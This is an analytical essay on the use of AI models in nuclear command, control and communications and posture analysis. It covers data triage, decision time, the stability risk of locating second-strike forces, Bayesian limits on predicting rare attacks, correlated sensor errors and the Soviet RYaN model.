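# AI in nuclear command and posture analysis, and why some states keep models on sovereign infrastructure

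## Nuclear command, posture analysis and where models enter

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, procedures and systems through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and transmits orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for Congress, repeats an estimate that the United States has 250 of these systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Many are old, and the Pentagon is replacing many of them at a time of rapid progress in machine learning. Nuclear-armed states are considering or adopting models for work that feeds nuclear decisions, such as reading intelligence, judging whether an adversary is preparing to attack, comparing arsenals and drafting options for a leader. There is debate over whether they should do so, and a narrower debate over whether such models may run on computers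 that a company or an ally controls, or only on the state's own.

Most of the public record concerns the United States, and even there it has large gaps. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, a primer from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, acknowledge that much of the system is classified and that they inferred the main function of several subsystems. Russia's network, like the American one, is large, inherited from the Cold War and under a single decision-maker. China's is simpler and has less old hardware to hinder the adoption of new technology. India and Pakistan each give authority to a body under the prime minister and keep their command hubs close to the political centre. Because of these differences, findings about the American system apply only loosely to India or China.

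### From a sensor to a head of government

US doctrine divides nuclear command into situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management. Dividing it instead into sensing, assessment, consultation, decision and the transmission of orders makes it easier to follow a single piece of information. Planning and force management go on long before this sequence begins, but they matter here because they determine the options a leader will choose from.

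When a missile is launched, infrared satellites detect the heat of its engine and send the data to command centres in near-real time, while ground radars track the missile. Software merges the feeds and compares them with preset thresholds for heat or for the shape of a trajectory. Saltini and colleagues report that in the American system, at least two independent kinds of sensor must detect the threat before an alert goes out, so a single faulty satellite should not be able to trigger an alert. The alert goes to command posts such as the National Military Command Center, where officers check it against further sources.

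If the warning still looks serious, the president joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defense and other advisers. Only the president can authorise the use of US nuclear weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on command authority; military advisers may advise the president and must then transmit and implement the order. According to the 2021 edition, missiles from Russian territory could arrive in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines nearer the coast in perhaps half that. Detection, assessment and launch procedures use up much of that time, and analysts estimate that they leave the president under 10 minutes to take in the warning, review the options and choose one.

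That figure applies to a president who wants to retaliate before the incoming warheads hit. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired US Air Force general Jack Shanahan (2025) points out that leaders may have days or weeks in other crises.

Once the president has decided, pre-programmed software composes an authenticated message, and several routes carry it to the forces. One route is the E-6B Mercury, a navy aircraft. According to IBTimes UK's *US Forces Rehearse Nuclear Crisis Response With E-6B 'Doomsday Planes'*, it connects the national leadership with ballistic-missile submarines and can also control the launch of land-based missiles.

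An intelligence report takes a slower route. An analyst might notice that an adversary's mobile launchers have left their garrison, but radar can't confirm what that means. The observation goes into an assessment and then a briefing, which may reach the president days before any launch, if one ever happens. When a launch alert arrives, the people on the emergency conference already have a view, formed from reports like this one, about whether an attack was likely.

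### Posture, anticipation and warning

A state's nuclear posture consists of its nuclear forces, how it deploys and alerts them, and the circumstances in which it says or plans that it would use them. Two states with the same number of warheads can have quite different postures if one stores its warheads apart from its missiles and the other keeps them mated and ready. Posture analysis, also called posture modelling, means modelling one's own and others' postures to judge balance, vulnerability and likely responses. For example, analysts might work out how many of their state's launchers would survive a surprise attack, and how a rival would react if their state sent two more submarines to sea.

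Threat anticipation is the attempt to estimate whether an adversary is preparing to attack, before anything has been launched. For example, analysts may try to judge whether missile launchers left their garrison for an exercise or for a war. Early warning detects an attack already under way, as when a satellite registers the heat of a rocket engine. Saltini and colleagues call both "strategic warning", as is common, but the two fail in different ways. When an early warning is false, a second sensor can show within minutes that the reported object is not there. Threat anticipation is harder to check because it concerns an intention, which the adversary's leaders may not have settled themselves.

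Decision support is software that summarises, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides. An example is a display that lists three possible responses and how long each remains open.

Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, underlies all of these. Deterrence depends heavily on it, because an adversary that expects to destroy every weapon in one attack has no retaliation to fear. States therefore put weapons where an attacker will struggle to find them, in submarines and on mobile launchers. In a made-up example, a state has 40 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of locating and destroying each one, independently of the others. On average four survive, and the chance that none does is 0.9⁴⁰, about 1.5 per cent. If the attacker's chance per launcher rises to 99 per cent, the chance that none survives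 is 0.99⁴⁰, about 67 per cent. Real launchers are not independent of one another, so the figures are only illustrative, but the risk of losing every launcher does rise steeply as the attacker gets better at finding them. Shanahan counts using AI to locate these weapons among its most destabilising uses, because if a rival's models can reliably find submarines and mobile launchers, a state loses confidence in its ability to retaliate and both sides have more reason to strike first. The example also shows why posture analysis is delicate, because the chance per launcher is itself an estimate and an error of a few percentage points can reverse the conclusion.

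### Which models, at which point

"AI" covers everything from fixed rules to chatbots, and people who disagree about whether NC3 already uses AI are often talking about different software.

The oldest kind of AI in nuclear command follows rules that a programmer wrote. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes early-warning systems that use such rules to identify a launch and its trajectory, then pass the result to human operators for validation. Planners have favoured this software because the same input always gives the same output and engineers can check why. Its use by the United States is about as well established as anything in this field. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises an unclassified 2025 workshop whose participants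 agreed that rule-based programs already combine data from several command centres for early warning.

Image and signal classifiers learn from labelled examples to assign a new image or sensor track to a category, which suits them to sensing and assessment. Agahi (2026) reports in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing a classifier for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it was likely to be a missile, and so reduce false tracks. She lists two further proposals: comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and searching sensor readings for patterns that point to broken equipment. None of the three is evidence of a fielded system. Data fusion has gone further. Pathfinder, a programme at the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North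 America, combines more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture, according to the command's own reports. Agahi also notes that classification has a limit, because recognising a launch is a different task from judging whether it is a threat, which depends on political and military context.

Forecasting models estimate what will happen next from patterns in past data. The uncontroversial application is maintenance. *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (Trevithick, 2025) reports that officers who spoke at a 2025 air force symposium wanted models that predict when NC3 equipment will need repair. The officers also wanted models that pick the fastest and most secure path for a presidential order through a network an enemy has partly compromised. That task is closer to optimisation than to forecasting and belongs to transmission.

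Threat anticipation is the harder application, and the best public document on it is a solicitation from the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon. *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, which closed on 24 September 2026, asks companies for software that will combine satellite imagery, radar, video and classified intelligence reports to uncover "predictive threat behaviors" that human analysts would miss. The outputs should come with transparent reasoning, a confidence score and a record of data provenance, and appear on screen within five seconds of the data's arrival, preferably within two. Alerts should be able to go to an analyst who reviews them, a person who only supervises, or an automated workflow. The solicitation is good evidence of what the Pentagon wants, but not that anyone can supply it. It covers space and missile threats in general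 and does not mention nuclear command.

In a simulation, unlike a classifier or a forecast, an analyst states the assumptions (numbers of launchers, accuracy, each side's doctrine) and the program computes the consequences. Simulations are used for planning and posture analysis, and the calculation about 40 launchers is a very small example. Learned models can supply a simulation's inputs or play the adversary. Admiral Richard Correll heads US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for the American nuclear arsenal. He told an intelligence conference in August 2026 that AI could provide wargaming systems to model missions quickly, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. Participants in the scientists' workshop were warier, and placed planning, targeting and decision support among the riskier uses. They singled out the prediction of adversary behaviour because there is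 little ground truth for training or testing such a model.

Large language models (LLMs), which learn from very large bodies of text and produce text in answer to a prompt, would be used in assessment and consultation, where staff condense reports and draft options. Evidence is thinnest for these stages. According to the workshop's summary, it is unclear whether the United States is considering generative AI for its nuclear forces. General Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor, said in 2024 that he would rather offer a president options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours, but he did not say what kind of model would make this possible. The tasks he named were planning, processing surveillance data and tracking the status of his forces. Saltini and colleagues point to partnerships in which OpenAI and Anthropic, two American AI companies, let government nuclear scientists test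 their models, and conclude that integration of cutting-edge AI into NC3 is highly likely to be under way. That is a large inference, because the partners are the Energy Department, its nuclear security agency and the weapons laboratories, none of which runs a command post.

### How far integration has gone

American official language on AI has changed. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's main statement of nuclear policy, did not mention AI. STRATCOM's 2025 statement to Congress describes opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". In September 2025 Shanahan nevertheless wrote that there was no evidence any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. His claim is compatible with the workshop's finding that AI was already there, provided he meant modern learned models and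 the participants meant old rule-based ones. It is harder to reconcile with STRATCOM's stated ambition, unless "directly" narrows his claim considerably.

The most recent informed assessment suggests that AI in nuclear operations is a lower priority for the Pentagon than either the hopes or the fears about it imply. Revisiting their 2024 essay for the magazine War on the Rocks in June, the analysts Scharre and Depp (2026) said that integrating AI into nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat". The department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and back-office work, and had used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in its operations in Iran. Some nuclear work continued, including on the cybersecurity of NC3. Old hardware may be part of the reason for the low priority, as participants in the 2025 workshop heard that much of the American system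 is not modern enough to run current AI.

So the core of the system is changing slowly while its surroundings change fast. Shanahan, who ran Project Maven, the Pentagon's early effort to apply image recognition to surveillance footage, argues that changes in the surroundings can be enough to affect a nuclear decision. That decision comes at the end of a long process, and many of its inputs come from conventional sensors, intelligence networks and planning tools that nobody classes as NC3, so errors in those systems can reach it.

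In a hypothetical case, an image-recognition model labels a dozen trucks at a depot as missile transporters, with a moderate confidence score. An analyst asks an LLM to summarise the day's imagery, and the summary includes a reference to increased missile activity but not the score. A second agency cites the summary, and a briefing officer, who has now seen the claim in two places, presents it as confirmed. This can happen without any component of NC3 malfunctioning. Saltini and colleagues' two-sensor rule covers launch alerts, but analysts can apply the same principle to intelligence only if someone knows that both reports come from the same source. Shanahan worries that decision-makers may not know a model was involved, and would require officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

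One objection is that leaders have always depended on filtered information and that human analysts also drop caveats. Shanahan partly concedes this, saying that some of the effects might not differ much from those before AI. He also cites no case in which a model's error reached a nuclear decision, so his argument rests on how the institutions are connected. In 2025 he judged LLMs too brittle and opaque for nuclear intelligence work, and models have improved a great deal since. But the concern remains even with better models. People check a tool less carefully as it improves, and one model can serve many offices at once, so its mistakes appear in all of them together and look like agreement.

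A model also differs from a human analyst in that somebody trained it, on data the user may never have seen, somebody runs the computers it runs on, and somebody can replace it overnight with a version that answers differently. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and most of the public debate has been about that decision. If people keep that control, does it still matter who built, hosts and can alter the models that inform them?

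## The case for using models in posture analysis

Who controls a model matters only if a state has good reason to use one. Even keen advocates of AI in nuclear command would keep it out of the launch decision. In the ChinaTalk interview *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear arms control, said that AI "has to be throughout" the US nuclear command, control and communications complex, but that pressing the button must stay with the president. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how a conflict might escalate, but thinks that reducing human involvement in launch decisions would probably do more harm than good.

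The case for using models in posture analysis rests on five claims. Analysts receive more data than they can read. Models process it faster, which gives leaders more time. Models can apply one method consistently and raise hypotheses that a staff has dismissed. Better assessment makes war through misperception less likely. And a state that doesn't use models will fall behind rivals that do. All five claims have some merit, but they are much easier to prove for some tasks than for others, and advocates often base their arguments on the tasks where proof is easier.

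### Maintenance is an easier case than posture

Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, starts from two extremes. Nobody serious proposes that a computer should decide to launch, and nobody minds if an officer's word processor completes a phrase. For everything in between he gives six conditions, each of which makes an application less risky:

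- mistakes cost little;
- companies already do something similar;
- people have time to review the output;
- there is a clear ground truth to check it against;
- the rest of the system still works if the AI fails;
- some independent mechanism can contain the worst failure.

Lin doesn't combine these into a score, because they measure different things, but an application makes more sense the more of them it meets.

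Predictive maintenance meets nearly all the criteria for a low-risk use of AI. If a model forecasts that a pump will fail within a month, engineers can inspect the pump, and a wrong forecast wastes a spare part. A model that estimates whether a rival would put its missiles on alert if two more submarines went to sea is harder to check, and a mistake could end up in a war plan. No company sells a close equivalent. The estimate can't be tested unless the submarines sail, and even then the rival may have acted for some other reason. Posture analysis usually allows time for review because most of it happens in peacetime, but much of it consists of judging intent, which Lin identifies as an inherently risky task to which AI is less suited.

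Two reports rank nuclear applications of AI more directly. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, compares them by benefit, risk and effect on stability. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), written for the Federation of American Scientists, sorts them into low, medium and high risk.

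| Application | Hruby and Miller | Hays |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance and logistics | Not ranked | Low |
| Network defence and communications | Most benefit, least risk | Low for monitoring links, medium for automatic rerouting |
| Wargaming | Clear benefit, manageable risk | Low for training exercises |
| Decision support | Real benefit, risks need close study | Medium for targeting and allocating forces, high in a fast-moving crisis |
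| Early warning | Real benefit, effect on stability depends on the sensors | High if opaque models drive the threat assessment |
| Automated retaliation | Highest risk | High |

They agree about the highest-risk and lowest-risk uses, but Hays is more worried about those in between. He argues that even network defence is not entirely safe, because software that reroutes messages around a damaged network could leave out a key decision-maker. A program that imitates an adversary is low-risk when it trains operators, but Hays would rate it near the top of the risk scale if it supplied a president with predictions in a crisis. A good record in exercises is therefore weak evidence for using the program in a real crisis.

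### More data than people can read

The volume of data is a growing problem. Hruby and Miller report that the Pentagon has considered a layer of dozens to hundreds of satellites to track hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre in flight and which ground radar detects late. People could not process that much data in the time available. Allison and Herzog (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that commercial satellites supply high-resolution pictures every day. They also give an example of sorting that suits software well, in which the organisation that monitors nuclear testing uses machine learning to tell earthquakes from explosions by combining seismic, acoustic and radioactivity readings.

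A model that sorts the data also determines what leaders see. Hays rates automatic triage in command centres as a medium risk because it could bias leaders' decisions. If a model wrongly ranks an image low, nobody looks at it, so nobody notices the mistake. States also add to their own need for models by buying more sensors, which produce more data to process. Hruby and Miller sketch how this could contribute to an arms race.

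Advocates can reply that staff without a model also select data, and do it worse, because what they read depends on what they have time for. Analysts can also check a model's selection by reading a random sample of what it discarded. Suppose they read 1,000 discarded images and find nothing important. If 3 in every 1,000 discarded images were important, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the analysts can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. Even so, if the model discards a million images a day, a rate just below that would mean it wrongly discards almost 3,000 of them.

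This claim has the most support of the five. It justifies using models to sort images and count launchers, but does much less to justify using them to infer what the launchers are for.

### Whether leaders get the time

Speed is appealing because a president may have under 10 minutes to decide. Hruby and Miller put the figure at about 15 minutes for an attack by land-based missiles, and regard AI in early warning as one way to extend that time. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) also accept that faster detection could give leaders more time to respond.

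Some of this time would come from sending alerts before a second sensor confirms them. In one of Hruby and Miller's scenarios, analysts have already seen launch preparations at a site when an infrared satellite detects a launch there. The system could send its alert at once, before radar confirms the launch, and correct it later if radar contradicts it. Leaders would gain minutes, but they would rely on one sensor during that time, which the two-sensor rule exists to prevent. Hays warns that automated acceleration can bypass the sensors needed for corroboration, and he would prioritize resilience over speed. A model is a clear gain when it does the same checks faster rather than postponing them until after the alert.

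An organisation under pressure won't necessarily use the time a model saves for thinking. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (Ford, 2026) quotes press reports that Project Maven lets an operator approve as many as 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. If the reports are right, operators used the time saved to approve more targets. Ford, who was a senior arms control official in the first Trump administration, says he can't judge from outside how well the system works. Maven is also a conventional targeting system, so the comparison with nuclear work is loose.

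In reply to such worries, Ford argues that a tool should be compared with what a president has now. As he understands it, a president facing an incoming attack would choose from a small menu of prepared strike plans, with little chance to change them. A decision-support tool might let the president ask to spare certain targets and see the likely military effect and civilian deaths within minutes. A large team of experienced advisers with days to work might do better, but no president in that position will have one. This argument is good even if the tool is fairly mediocre. It does depend on the tool accurately flagging where it may be wrong, since the president would have no time to find its errors.

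I think the disagreement turns on what sets the deadline.

After a launch, the warheads' flight time sets a deadline that neither staff can change, so a minute saved in assessment gives the president another minute to decide. Before a launch, each side's deadline depends on how soon it thinks the other might act. If both staffs can produce strike options in two minutes, neither leader can count on having an afternoon to decide. Posture analysis and threat anticipation mostly take place before any launch, when it is least certain that faster analysis will give leaders more time.

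### Consistency and neglected hypotheses

Human staffs change their methods when personnel change, and they get used to explanations that have worked before. A model can apply the same method to every month of a ten-year record, so a change in the result reflects a change in the data. It may also suggest something nobody had considered. Hruby and Miller cite AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat human players at the board game Go with moves people had never played. Hays hopes for tools that point out non-obvious options in a crisis and simulate how an adversary would react to them.

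Go is easier for a program to learn than conflict is, however, because its rules are fixed and the final score shows who won. A program can play itself millions of times and learn from the results. Hruby and Miller suggest that a model might play out a conflict against itself in the same way, if such training proves possible and reliable. But nobody knows what rules a frightened government would follow, so the model would learn to handle the conflict its designers imagined, which may differ from a real one. Lin adds that machine learning finds correlations but can't by itself identify causes, which are often what posture analysts need to know. Consistency is also a drawback when a method contains a mistaken assumption, because the method will make the same mistake every month.

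A model's hypothesis can be useful without being true, provided that someone can test it. Suppose a model finds that fuel trucks tend to reach a missile base on nights when a certain naval transmitter is active, and staff had always treated the two as unrelated. Analysts can test the link by pointing a satellite at the base the next time the transmitter comes on. But if a model produces 50 such ideas a week and each takes an analyst a day to check, the state needs ten analysts working five-day weeks to keep up, perhaps for one idea that turns out to matter.

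The claim is strongest for hypotheses about things a sensor can observe. Hypotheses about an adversary's intentions may be impossible to test. Language models are the natural tool for generating them, but Su and colleagues point to several studies and wargames in which such models showed a potential to contribute to escalation.

### Better pictures and the fear of a disarming strike

States can stumble into war because they misjudge one another, so a more accurate picture of each other's actions ought to help prevent it. Hruby and Miller imagine a panic spreading on social media while an AI-aided assessment shows that no massive attack is under way, which would relieve the pressure to use nuclear weapons.

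Ford doubts that this extends to the central problems of deterrence and escalation control. These depend on the hopes, fears and moral judgements of particular leaders, and he finds it far from obvious that anyone can automate them, even with very good AI. Even if he is right, a model could still be useful, because people also misjudge plain facts, such as how many launchers have left their garrison, and correcting those errors doesn't require software that understands a foreign leader.

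The harder objection concerns the facts themselves. Suppose state A trains a model to follow state B's 40 mobile launchers on satellite images. In quiet times, this helps A. If the launchers leave their garrison for an exercise every October, A can see from past records that this October looks like the others, and is less likely to mistake the exercise for preparations for war. But B also learns that A can find its launchers.

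To destroy a launcher, A must find it and then hit it before it moves. If the model raises A's chance of finding each launcher from 50 to 99 per cent, and A has an 80 per cent chance of destroying a launcher it has found, the chance of B losing any given launcher rises from 40 to about 79 per cent. The average number of survivors among B's 40 launchers falls from 24 to about 8. If the launchers' fates are independent, the chance that none survives is 0.792⁴⁰, or less than one in 10,000, so B can almost certainly still retaliate.

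But B doesn't know A's figures. If B's planners assume that A would also destroy 99 per cent of the launchers it found, the chance of losing each one becomes 98 per cent, and the chance of losing all 40 is about 45 per cent. A's forces are the same in both calculations. B has only made a more cautious guess about something it can't inspect, as military planners are expected to do. Ford argues that finding a weapon is much less destabilising if the finder can't also strike it reliably, but the other side may not believe that the finder lacks this ability.

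B could keep its launchers dispersed and ready, build more of them, or adopt launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before the warheads land. Hruby and Miller expect that fear of detection could push countries with small arsenals towards larger ones and towards launch on warning or first use, and Su and colleagues describe similar pressures. A's model would correctly classify any of these changes as threatening. A would still have a clear view of B, but B, which was fairly calm before, would now be alarmed, and its false alarms would be more dangerous to A.

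Submarines raise the same problem, and it's hard to say which country would suffer most. American missile submarines hide in the open ocean, and Britain relies on submarines for its entire deterrent. Russia and China keep theirs in defended waters near home, which Ford thinks might become transparent sooner because there is less sea to search. Both countries also depend far more than the United States does on mobile land-based missiles. American forces had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile Scud missiles in 1991, and Ford offers no measurements of how much AI has changed this. Hruby and Miller wrote in 2021 that there were still many technical obstacles to locating submarines.

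Advocates answer that a state can use the same methods on its own forces. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), which Scharre and Depp later revisited, claims that AI could make second-strike forces more resilient. A state might run tracking software on pictures of its own launchers, see which ones an enemy could follow, and change their routes. Hruby and Miller mention camouflage designed to fool image-recognition software. Such work threatens nobody's ability to retaliate and may reduce the temptation to launch on warning. It is probably the best use of models in posture analysis. But software that finds a state's own launchers will also find a rival's, and the rival has no way of knowing that the state has used it only on its own forces.

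### What rivals are doing

The argument from rivalry is that Russia and China will use these models anyway, so a state that holds back only weakens itself. Both the factual claim about rivals and the inference from it are less solid than they sound.

Public evidence for the factual claim is thin. In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a 2023 study for the State Department, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues call it likely that the United States, Russia and China will each explore nuclear applications of AI, which is some way short of fielding them. Hruby and Miller reported in 2021 that Russia had announced AI for decision-making at its national defence command centre in Moscow, which handles both nuclear and conventional threats, and that China had revealed systems that merge data from many sources for its commanders. They added that the Chinese systems are hard to assess because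 little information is public. They found only unconfirmed media reports of some AI in Perimeter, the Soviet-built system for retaliating if the leadership is dead. In 2025 Lin wrote that the public did not know how any specific country used AI for any specific purpose in nuclear command. Hays tells the United States to anticipate increasingly sophisticated AI in Russian and Chinese systems, which is sensible planning but isn't evidence that the systems exist.

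An analyst in Beijing could likewise quote STRATCOM's stated ambitions for AI and conclude that China must hurry. Yet Hays finds no explicit American decision to put AI into the critical decision points of NC3. Each side could be racing in response to the other's public statements.

If rivals are adopting these models, the importance of keeping up depends on what a state would fall behind in. Deterrence requires that enough weapons survive to retaliate, not that a state have the faster staff or the better forecast. If a rival's model threatens those weapons, the state needs to hide or protect them better, and a similar model of its own helps only as far as it serves that purpose. If the rival's model only drafts options more quickly, a state with secure forces can accept being slower.

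Lin gives the best reply to the case for restraint. States can't rely on an agreement to hold back, because nobody could verify that the others were complying. Satellites can photograph a missile silo under construction, but an inspector can't tell what a computer does without seeing the code it actually runs, and a determined government could disguise that code. A state that abstains should therefore expect nothing in return, and may give up tools that are useful for other reasons. The hope that others will follow is then no reason to abstain, but a state still has reason to avoid an unreliable model, since a rival's having one too doesn't make it more reliable.

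## Predicting attacks that almost never happen

Engineers usually test a model's reliability on cases whose outcome they already know. Threat anticipation lacks the cases that matter most, because nobody has ever attacked a nuclear-armed state with nuclear weapons. The only nuclear attacks in history, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, hit a country without nuclear weapons. So nobody has a record of what satellites and intercepted messages would show in the weeks before an attack on a nuclear-armed state.

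Developers have to train and test models on substitutes for real nuclear attacks. Military exercises are plentiful and involve real launchers, crews and radio traffic, but every one so far has ended without a nuclear attack, so a model trained on them gets only examples of peace. Simulations can include as many attacks as their designers like, but all of them are imagined. Conventional wars supply real attacks by governments that were trying to hide their plans, but the preparations differ. An invading army has to bring up troops, fuel and field hospitals over weeks, while a nuclear attacker may need few visible preparations. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984), an East German record of talks with Soviet intelligence, reports a KGB estimate that about a third of the adversary's nuclear forces were always at high readiness.

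A company's overall accuracy doesn't show how well its model predicts rare attacks. Users need to know how often the model raises an alarm when an attack is coming and how often it does so when none is. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that Stanley McChrystal, a retired US general, credits Rhombus, an AI company he advises, with predicting Russia's invasion of Ukraine better than the US national security apparatus did. One of the company's products made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000, or 78 per cent, were accurate. But a program that predicted no nuclear attack every day since 1949, when the Soviet Union became the second nuclear-armed state, would have been right about 28,000 times in a row with no ability to detect a coming attack.

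### What an alarm is worth

How worried a leader should be when the alarm sounds depends on the base rate of attacks as well as those two figures. Bayes' rule combines all three.

Call an attack A and an alarm W, for warning. The vertical bar means "given", so P(W | A) is the probability of an alarm on a day when an attack is coming. The leader wants P(A | W), the probability that an attack is coming given that the alarm has sounded. There are two ways to work out the probability that both happen on the same day. One starts from the attack and gives P(A) × P(W | A). The other starts from the alarm and gives P(W) × P(A | W). The two must be equal, so dividing by P(W) gives

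P(A | W) = P(W | A) × P(A) ÷ P(W).

Every alarm is either true or false, so P(W) = P(W | A) × P(A) + P(W | no A) × P(no A). The chance that an alarm is true equals the number of true alarms divided by the number of all alarms.

In an example with invented numbers, the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 1,000,000. A model detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 in 10,000 days without an attack. Over 100 million days there would be 100 attacks, of which the model would catch 99, and about 10,000 false alarms. The model would be right on 99.99 per cent of days, but only about 1 per cent of its alarms (99 of roughly 10,100) would be true.

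Now suppose a crisis raises the chance of an attack to 1 in 1,000 a day, while the model stays the same. Over a million such days there would be 1,000 attacks, with 990 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so an alarm would now mean about a 91 per cent chance of attack.

The alarm has gone from "almost certainly false" to "probably true" because someone entered a different base rate, and we don't have a historical figure for that rate. The table shows how likely an alarm is to be real at four daily base rates, and how likely 28,000 days without an attack would be at each rate.

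| Assumed chance of attack per day | Chance that an alarm is true | Chance of no attack in 28,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 97% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% | 76% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | Practically zero |

The record since 1949 makes 1 in 10,000 look unlikely and rules out 1 in 1,000 as the figure for ordinary times. It is barely enough to distinguish between the first two rows, although an alarm is nine times as likely to be real in the second as in the first. It is even less useful for estimating the risk in a crisis, because there have been few serious nuclear crises and no two were much alike. The figure of 1 in 1,000 therefore has to be a judgement, and whoever makes it can easily count the same evidence twice. If leaders raised their estimate because a rival's launchers had left their garrison, and the alarm is based on the same launchers, then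 91 per cent is too high.

The other two inputs, the detection rate and the false alarm rate, are no easier to verify. To be 95 per cent confident that a model detects at least 99 per cent of attacks, testers would have to see it catch 299 attacks in a row. To be equally confident that it raises a false alarm on no more than 1 day in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 days, or 82 years, with no attack and no false alarm. They could replay old data instead of waiting, but only as far back as the archive goes.

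### When a second sensor agrees

The usual remedy for false alarms is to check a second source, and Saltini and colleagues assume that strategic-warning systems will use AI to combine data from several sensors to reduce false positives. How well that works depends on whether the sensors tend to give false alarms at the same time.

In the ordinary-day example, a second sensor with the same error rates as the first confirms 98 of the 99 true alarms. If its errors are independent of the first sensor's, it also confirms one of the 10,000 false alarms. Of the 99 double alarms, 98 are then true, so the second alarm raises the chance of attack from 1 per cent to 99 per cent. But if half of the first sensor's false alarms have a cause that also sets off the second sensor, the second confirms 5,000 false alarms, and a double alarm means about a 2 per cent chance of attack. Even if only 1 per cent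 of the false alarms carry over, the chance of attack after a double alarm is about 50 per cent.

Infrared satellites and ground radars detect launches through different physics, so their errors are reasonably close to independent. Sunlight on a cloud can cause a false alarm from the satellite, but it won't produce a radar track. Two models that predict threats are more likely to make the same mistakes, since they may be trained on the same archive or use the same satellite imagery.

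Accurate sensor reports can also mislead. A large exercise sends launchers out of their garrison, increases coded radio traffic and moves commanders into bunkers. Three sensors could report all of this accurately, and their reports would agree because the exercise caused all three changes. A program that treated the reports as independent evidence of an attack would wrongly become very confident that one was coming.

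### RYaN

The Soviet Union tried to anticipate an American attack in this way through a project called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The fullest public account of its computer model is in an American report, *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), in which the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed how US intelligence had interpreted Soviet fears in the early 1980s. The US government declassified most of the report in 2015.

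According to the board, the KGB built the model in the 1970s and put it into service in 1979, after telling the Politburo that the agency could no longer assess the strategic balance without one. The database held 40,000 weighted elements, which reportedly covered the military, political and economic factors the Soviets considered decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour pool and currency reserves.

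The model set the combined power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. KGB specialists thought a score of 60 would keep their country safe from a first strike, and regarded 70 as a desirable margin. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. If it fell below the critical threshold of 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The board repeats a claim that the Soviet Union would have attacked pre-emptively within a few weeks of falling below 40. Censors blacked out the words before this claim, so outsiders can't tell who made it or what it was based on. The board found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans on the basis of the score.

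The model therefore measured relative power rather than preparations to attack. Its designers assumed that the United States might strike if it got far enough ahead, so a slump in the Soviet economy would move the score towards the danger line even if the Americans did nothing. No past case could show that the line belonged at 40 rather than 30 or 50. The underlying worry had some basis, since US simulations that the board cites suggest that after a surprise attack Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their war aims required. The board suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders partly because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

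Intelligence officers abroad used a list of indicators to look for actual preparations for an attack. In *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Schaefer, Jones and Fischer introduce East German files that include a catalogue of 292 indicators. Officers were to watch the White House parking lot, and were asked in a 1983 telegram about stocks in blood banks. The board adds the movement of rare paintings. Fischer, a retired CIA officer, thinks some indicators, such as the mass slaughter of cattle, mirrored what the Warsaw Pact would do before a war. He also thinks the KGB may have been drawing on Hitler's invasion of 1941. If so, the KGB, like today's developers, was learning from a conventional attack because it had no nuclear one to study.

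Fischer found no sign that the KGB or its East German partner had weighted the indicators or decided how many would amount to a warning. In 1986 the East Germans reported that they could cover 226 of the 292 indicators, but that figure doesn't show whether the indicators would have predicted an attack.

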